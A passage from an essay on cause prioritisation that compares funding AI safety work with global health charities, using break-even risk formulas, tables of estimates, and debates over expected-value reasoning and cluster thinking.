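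Loi and colleagues propose a longer chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation countries fail to stop an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. But that is itself a comparison of probabilities, and they give no more evidence for it than the forecasters they criticize give for theirs.

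Some technical work applies to both near-term AI and transformative scenarios. A language model learns to write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions from text in its training data, and companies use similar methods to prevent both. Research on how AI systems reach their answers could reveal discrimination in a loan decision or deception in a much more powerful system. Richards and colleagues agree that some work on existential risk brings immediate benefits, including research on how to detect manipulation by AI.

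Such overlap matters most to people who distrust the estimates of catastrophe. Suppose three projects cost the same. Project A saves 100 lives by reducing present harms. Project B saves 400 in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction. Project C saves 80 by reducing present harms and 240 in expectation by reducing the risk of extinction. If the extinction figures are right, B is best. If they are ten times too high, B saves only 40 lives, while A saves 100 and C saves 104. As long as the figures are not too low, C does at least four fifths as much good as the better of the other two. A donor who cannot decide which estimate to believe therefore loses little by choosing C.

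Few projects overlap this much, and some conflict. Richards and colleagues fear that restricting the open release of AI models, which might keep dangerous systems from people who would misuse them, would also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. The AI Futures Project replies that most attempts to regulate AI for safety have included exemptions for open-source projects.

Kapoor and Narayanan return to this conflict in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, but think restrictions can delay this by a few months at most, because openly available models soon match the leading ones. They would use that time to make society more resilient to attacks. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals and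 power grids could use AI to find weaknesses in their own software.

A few months could matter a great deal if AI is about to become much more capable. But most resilience measures are useful against both a criminal with a chatbot and an out-of-control AI system. The two sides also agree on several policies, including whistleblower protections and mandatory reports of AI incidents. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about three quarters allies and one quarter opponents.

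### What should count as AI safety

This overlap raises the question of what "AI safety" should mean. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions. The *Safety Conception* includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The *Catastrophic Conception* includes only work on catastrophic harm from future systems, and the *Engineering Conception* includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering. They find that many people in the field endorse the first definition but follow the second in practice, treating research on bias or privacy as marginal.

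One argument for the Safety Conception is that it explains why existing research belongs to a single field. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on present systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run nearly the same experiment, and only the team that mentioned future superhuman systems would be doing AI safety. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether AI systems would seek power, along with many proposals for regulation.

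They also argue on practical grounds that a field that ranks projects only by how much harm they prevent should do better than one that excludes some projects in advance. Researchers who study misinformation may have insights that help others detect deception by AI, and governments should hear from both groups. A narrow definition also lets a company advertise its commitment to safety while resisting rules about the products it sells now.

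Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority under the broader definition, in response to some people's fear that it would lose out. They say it would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work, though they suspect it does not.

That answer depends on people being able to judge how much harm each project prevents. Reviewers may favor projects with measurable results and could neglect speculative work, even if its expected value is higher, unless a place is protected for it. Researchers in a field defined by catastrophe could make the opposite mistake, because they never have to show that their work prevents more harm than the alternatives. The choice of definition affects which errors people are likely to make, but it cannot settle which projects do the most good. Someone who adopts the broad definition still has to compare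 a sure reduction in bias with an uncertain reduction in the risk of extinction.

### When the long term is a few years away

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Häggström recalls that until about 2021, most estimates put transformative AI decades away. By 2024 many had fallen to less than ten years, and Häggström proposed that people stop using "long-term" for a danger that leading experts thought might arrive within the decade. The label is even more misleading given the forecasts of November 2026, which give a substantial chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. On those forecasts, catastrophe from transformative AI could come before driverless cars replace most human drivers.

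Shorter forecasts for advanced AI change two of the four dimensions that Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguished. The impact may come sooner, and the systems that would cause it are closer to today's. The danger remains as extreme as before, and the forecasts provide little evidence about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe. People who work on present harms because they think advanced AI is far away lose that reason if they accept the forecasts, but those who do so because they want solid evidence can accept them and keep the same priorities.

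Short timelines also reduce the value of slow near-term projects. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If the fleet grew a hundredfold tomorrow, it would prevent about 32,000 such crashes in seven years. Even if each crash would have killed someone, that would be equivalent to only four microdooms. Most of the benefit of driverless cars would come later. If transformative AI arrives first and goes well, it may make driving safe without today's effort, and if it destroys humanity, nobody will be left to benefit. Work that reduces harm this year, such as correcting a hiring tool, loses much less of its value.

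Research on present systems is also more valuable if dangerous systems are coming soon. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that anyone who justifies such research by its effect on future catastrophes must assume that its lessons will carry over to future systems. That assumption is easier to accept if the dangerous systems are two years away than if they are thirty years away.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that hospitals, courts and factories may still take decades to trust AI with important decisions. The AI Futures Project thinks they are focusing on the slowest adopters. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and a company can use AI for its own research without waiting for other sectors to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore gives little protection if the first danger comes from inside AI companies. Richards and colleagues may be right that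 people will have time to notice the danger if it comes from giving AI control over the wider economy.

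## How far the estimates must change before the conclusion changes

A donor choosing between AI safety work and bed nets needs to know only whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is above or below the level at which the two options do equal good, and how far that level moves when the other estimates change.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that AI kills nearly everyone, r the share of that risk that an extra dollar of safety work removes, and N the number of lives at stake. The dollar then saves p × r × N lives in expectation. If it would save B lives elsewhere, the two uses are equally good when p × r × N = B. Solving for p gives the *break-even probability*:

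p* = B / (r × N)

Suppose the alternative is a charity that saves a life for $5,000, so that B is 0.0002, and that only the 8 billion people now alive count. For r, suppose $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk, for instance by lowering it from 10 to 9.9 percent. Greaves and MacAskill made the same assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. A dollar then removes one part in 100 billion, and

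p* = 0.0002 / (10⁻¹¹ × 8 × 10⁹) = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent

Someone who goes by expected value and accepts these figures should prefer AI safety work if they put the risk above 0.25 percent. Other values of r and N give other thresholds:

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 8 billion lives at stake | 90 billion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0.09% | 0.008% | 0.000007% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.00002% |
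| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 0.001% | Over 100% | 22% | 0.02% |

We get the first row if each doubling of effort removes 5 percent of the risk and the effort so far is worth $1.85 billion. The last row is close to what Jones assumes about early spending in his model, where the best budget is zero if the risk is low enough.

The group medians in the earlier sections are 0.12 percent for the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, 0.38 percent for the superforecasters, 3 percent for the AI experts in the same tournament as the superforecasters, 5 percent for the surveyed AI researchers and 25 percent for the leaders in AI safety. If $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk and only present people count, every estimate except the skeptics' is above the threshold, though the superforecasters' is just above it. If $1 billion removes 0.1 percent of the risk, the superforecasters' estimate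 is far too low and the tournament experts' barely passes. If it removes 0.001 percent, bed nets save more present lives even if catastrophe is certain. With 100 trillion lives at stake, every group's estimate passes every threshold in the table.

The comparison slightly favors AI safety, because some of these medians include catastrophes that people would survive.

We can also fix p and solve for r. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent should prefer safety work if $1 billion removes at least 0.66 percent of the risk. At the AI researchers' 5 percent, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent of the risk.

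### What the money would do otherwise

B depends on who is spending the money. Jones values a life at $10 million, which is the most Jones thinks is worth paying to save one. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) objected to this figure because GiveWell's charities save a life for about $5,000, and inferred that the same money would save far more lives in global health. But the $5,000 should be compared with the cost of saving a life through safety work, which is $1,250 if the risk is 1 percent and $1 billion removes 1 percent of it.

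The alternative use of the money matters. If a government's other options save a citizen's life for $10 million, B is 2,000 times smaller for that government than for a donor to bed nets. Even if the United States counted only its own 330 million people, its break-even risk would be about 0.003 percent.

Some donors would compare AI safety with animal welfare instead. In one published model, campaigns for cage-free hens do about 60 times as much good per dollar as bed nets if a conscious hen's capacity for welfare averages 29 percent of a human's, and about four times as much if it averages 1 to 4 percent. Comparing AI safety with these campaigns instead of bed nets raises the break-even risk from 0.25 percent to about 15 percent in the first case and about 1 percent in the second.

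Funders often state costs per *basis point*, a hundredth of a percentage point, which equals 100 microdooms. Lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 present lives in expectation, and GiveWell's charities would need about $4 billion to save as many. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* estimates that AI safety research has cost $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. It assumes that the field has lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in it for three to seven years at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 each per year. The whole range is below $4 billion, but it measures the field's average cost so far, not the cost of reducing risk further, and it leaves out any harm the field has done.

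The essay also warns against paying as much as something is worth when it is available for less. In its example, good headphones are worth $6,000 or more to the buyer, but an excellent pair sells for less than $500. Similarly, a funder who has already decided to work on existential risk should not pay $4 billion to reduce that risk by a basis point if a better project can do so for a few million. Being more cost-effective than bed nets is therefore a low standard for choosing among AI safety grants.

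When a funder compares two projects that reduce the same risk, p and N are the same for both and cancel out, so only their effects per dollar matter. One set of models leaves out p and counts the research that training programs produce, adjusted for quality and relevance. Estimates for the programs ranged from about 5 to 29,000 adjusted years of research per $1 million. This method makes the programs easier to compare, but it does not count work on policy.

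### What one career is worth

In 2022, someone considering a career in AI safety made a table to see how far their views would have to change before the career no longer looked worthwhile. Each column combined different views about AI and the long-term future, and most assumed slow progress towards human-level AI. In the most pessimistic column, the field has plenty of staff but little chance of success, and humanity will probably die out soon for some other reason. In the next column, the career is worthwhile only if future people count. In all the others, it is worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

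The table's author concluded that someone would need to hold a rather specific combination of confident beliefs to reject the career. The median scenario mattered surprisingly little because most of the expected value came from less likely scenarios. For the same reason, the author expected the work to look less impressive in hindsight.

The first conclusion needs qualifying. Since the inputs are multiplied, mild pessimism about several of them can lower the result as much as extreme pessimism about one. Someone who thinks that each of five inputs is a third of the usual estimate gets a result 243 times lower without holding any extreme belief. But they need to be confident in the low result as a whole, because if they give it 90 percent and the usual result 10 percent, the average is still 25 times the low one.

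In 2026 a first-year university student built a calculator to compare a career in AI safety with donating to GiveWell's charities. The student wanted a cautious estimate that would persuade skeptical friends, and used an AI system to help find sources. The main inputs were:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Supposedly from the forecasting group Samotsvety |
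| Share of the risk that each doubling of research removes | 5% | A suggestion in an online comment |
| Working years before human-level AI | 3.6 | A forecast of its arrival in about 2033 |
| Output compared with the average researcher | 30% at first, later 70% | Publication records at Norwegian universities |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgment |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Present people, plus later generations that may die out for other reasons |
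| Cost of saving a life by donating | $5,400 | $4,000, adjusted for the effects of advanced AI |

By this calculation, the career would save about 3,400 lives in expectation, as many as would be saved by donating $5.1 million a year until human-level AI arrives. Using the superforecasters' risk of 0.38 percent halves the estimate. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the equivalent donation falls to about $450,000 a year, which is still more than almost any graduate can give.

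In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group had estimated the risk at 25 percent, not 0.75 percent. The date for human-level AI was also wrong, because the student had taken it from a 2023 forecast and attributed it to January 2026. The student could not say where the 0.75 percent came from and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. With 25 percent, the same calculation gives about $170 million a year.

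A 33-fold error went unnoticed partly because published estimates vary so much that 0.75 percent looked reasonable. The student had defended that figure as falling between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts'. The final answer didn't reveal the error either, because nobody can observe how many lives a researcher saves in expectation. This error made safety work look less valuable, so correcting it strengthened the conclusion. An equal error in the opposite direction would make a career worth $150,000 a year in donations look worth $5 million a year.

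Professional estimates contain similar errors. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* quotes a model in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6 percent, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the cost per basis point should be at least $130 million to $330 million, about 80 times as much.

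### Which estimates matter most

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a tenfold change in any input changes the break-even probability tenfold. An input's influence therefore depends on how much reasonable people disagree about it. The ranges below come from the estimates in this and earlier sections.

| Input | Range | Orders of magnitude | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people could live, if all of them count | About 50 billion to 10²⁴ | 13 | Factual |
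| Whether future people count | 8 billion, or any figure in the row above | 1 to 14 | Moral |
| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 0.001% to 2.7% | More than 3 | Factual |
| Cost of saving a life in the best alternative | $5,000 to $10 million | More than 3 | Depends on who is choosing |
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.12% to 25% | More than 2 | Factual |

Of the estimates in the table, p(doom) has the narrowest range, although it gets most of the public attention. Its range would be wider if we used individual answers instead of group medians, but so would the other ranges.

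The estimated size of the future has by far the widest range, and it determines whether the other disagreements can change the conclusion. Two people who both think 100 trillion lives are at stake can have risk estimates that differ by a factor of 100 and still both rank AI safety above bed nets. If they count only people now alive, the same difference can lead one to favor AI safety and the other bed nets.

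Moral disagreement is harder to reduce to a single number than factual disagreement. In the second column of the 2022 table, someone could still reject the career by assigning a credence of about 0.01 percent or less to views that value future lives. The table's source questions whether anyone should be that sure such views are wrong. The cut-off also depends on the size of the future, since 100 trillion lives weighted by 0.01 percent still count as 10 billion, slightly more than the present population. Weighting lives this way is difficult because different moral views have no common unit.

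Tractability probably causes the most disagreement among people who count only present lives. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives two rough calculations of how long a researcher must work to save one life. The deliberately pessimistic one gives about a year, which is slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year, and the one using the author's best guesses gives five minutes.

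The results differ by a factor of about 24,000, and we can see where it comes from:

- **Success of the field.** A 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 percent becomes a 50 percent chance of lowering it by 5 percent, a factor of 250.
- **Years of life at stake.** These rise from 83 billion to 500 billion, a factor of 6.
- **Number of researchers.** This falls from 10,000 to 2,500, a factor of 4.
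- **Years of work.** These fall from 20 to 5, another factor of 4.

Neither calculation includes p, so both are correct only if the reductions are in percentage points. If the reductions are shares of the existing risk, we still have to multiply by its probability, p. If p is 10 percent, the year becomes ten years and the five minutes become 50.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p and r as independent, but they may be connected. If AI is hard to control, the risk is high and each dollar probably achieves less. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the easy one, the risk is 0.1 percent and $1 billion removes 5 percent of it. In the hard one, the risk is 20 percent and $1 billion removes 0.1 percent of it. Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness gives a reduction of about 26 basis points per $1 billion. Calculating the reduction in each world and then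 averaging gives only 1.25 basis points, so averaging the inputs separately overstates the benefit about twentyfold. In Froolow's survey, the connections between answers had the opposite effect, and averaging separately gave too low an estimate.

N can also depend on p, as in Thorstad's model, where a constant high risk shortens the future that safety work protects.

The formula also assumes that safety work lowers the risk. Suppose it does so with probability q and otherwise raises the risk by the same amount. Then r has to be multiplied by 2q − 1:

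| Chance that the work helps | Multiplier for r | Break-even risk in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.31% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| 50% or less | Zero or negative | None |

A commenter on the 2026 calculator said its biggest omission was the possibility of harm, because some past research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The commenter thought nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. Another commenter argued that even useless research does harm by taking attention from better ideas. If so, q could be low even if the research did no direct harm.

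Finally, the arrival of advanced AI can change the value of the alternative. The calculator included three possibilities. If AI goes well (28.5 percent probability), it soon eliminates malaria and poverty, and a donation keeps only 10 percent of its value because the child would have been saved anyway. If there is a catastrophe (0.2 percent), a child saved at age two dies about two years later, so the donation keeps 3 percent. If human-level AI has not arrived (71.3 percent), the donation keeps its full value. The average is 74 percent, which raises the cost of saving a life from $4,000 to $5,400.

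The first of these discounts is probably a mistake. A net handed out this year mostly prevents deaths in the next few years, and AI that eliminates malaria in 2033 cannot save a child who died in 2027. If AI goes well, the child saved by the net may live much longer than usual, which would make the donation more valuable. The discount makes sense only for work whose benefits would have come after AI solved the problem.

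The student did not discount safety work similarly, because preventing a catastrophe is worth the same whenever it would have happened. But short timelines lower r if research takes years to produce results. They therefore reduce the value of slow work on both sides of the comparison, so the break-even risk can rise or fall.

### Whether to trust such large results

Karnofsky's 2011 essay for GiveWell gave a statistical reason to distrust calculations of this kind. An estimate is only one piece of evidence, and we should combine it with a *prior*, our existing belief about how much good an action usually does. BeerAdvocate adjusts its beer ratings in a similar way. It adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

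For donations, Karnofsky supposed that the value of actions follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates that an action is worth X, and the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1)

An estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes 0.001. Larger estimates end up with lower values, as long as their uncertainty grows in proportion. By this standard, dividing an enormous estimate by 100 "to be conservative" is not nearly enough.

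The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that we should adjust estimates, but he rejected a normal prior for cases with extreme stakes. A normal distribution makes very large values almost impossible from the start. Suppose we instead use a prior with a thicker tail, measured in orders of magnitude, in which a typical action is about as good as bed nets, give or take a factor of ten. Someone then estimates that AI safety is 10,000 times as good as bed nets, with a typical error of a factor of 100. After the adjustment, the median value of AI safety is only about 6 times that of bed nets, but the mean is about 50 times. The adjustment greatly reduces the claimed advantage, but AI safety still ranks above bed nets.

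Dario Amodei, who worked out the essay's mathematics and later co-founded Anthropic, defended the essay on practical grounds. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought that calculating it explicitly was often the wrong way to pursue it, much as simulating every particle would be the wrong way to explain the Second World War. In his view, people who achieve a lot rarely multiply probabilities by payoffs, though they are good at telling large effects from small ones.

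The optimizer's curse is another reason to distrust the estimates, and *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* points out that it applies even when every estimate is unbiased. The effect grows with the size of the errors. If ten causes are equally good and each estimate has a typical error of a factor of ten, the best-looking cause will typically appear about 35 times better than it is. With errors of a factor of 100, that rises to about 1,200 times. AI safety often ranks first in these comparisons, and the inputs to its estimates are among the least tested.

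Karnofsky extended his criticism to decision-making in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). *Sequence thinking* combines every consideration in one model, as the break-even formula does. *Cluster thinking* considers a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight given to any uncertain perspective. Under this limit, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times better.

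His example compares vaccinating children with research that might help humanity settle space. A sequence thinker reduces the estimated value of space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 percent in turn to account for various doubts. Together these reductions shrink the estimate 8,000-fold, but space research may still rank first. A cluster thinker chooses vaccination because it has better evidence, a better organization and the support of experts behind it.

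Karnofsky thought cluster thinking led to better decisions because one missing or mistaken number can ruin a long calculation. He gave the example of a forecasting system in which one part produces a result ten billion times larger than the others, which would make a programmer suspect a bug. He also asked readers to imagine being drunk and finding a clever argument for jumping from a height. He thought a firm limit on strange conclusions would protect them better than trying to correct the argument.

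But he also thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and makes assumptions visible. He had resisted longtermists' views about global catastrophic risks, then found that their research was more thorough than he had assumed. He recommended sequence thinking for exploring ideas and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours replied that limiting every argument's weight can make us ignore real differences in size. For example, he said a cluster thinker might not change their view of space settlement if astronomers discovered that the universe was 10²² times larger than we thought. He suspected that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes but make them where the most is at stake, so their average results could be worse. Karnofsky disagreed because he thought sequence thinking often produces plainly irrational choices, such as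 the drunk's jump. Nick Beckstead argued that several minor objections that we are confident in, such as that an action would be rude or break company policy, should not outweigh an uncertain argument about a nuclear meltdown.

Carl Shulman thought that gaps of many orders of magnitude between causes often come from treating the causes unequally. An analyst may include effects on future generations for one cause but not the other, or assume political campaigns for one and direct aid for the other. He expected the gap to shrink a great deal if both causes were given their most optimistic case. This applies to the break-even table, which counts future lives for AI safety but not for bed nets, although bed nets also have large long-run effects in some of the population models that Alexandrie and Eden discuss.

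Cotton-Barratt suggested that when two ways of thinking give very different answers, someone should look for the assumption responsible. For example, a cautious donor may find that AI safety looks thousands of times better than bed nets in a calculation but only somewhat better by other standards. If most of the gap comes from N, more research on AI safety methods will not close it. If most of it comes from r, a funder can at least check whether past projects produced results that AI companies use, and lower the estimate of r if they did not.
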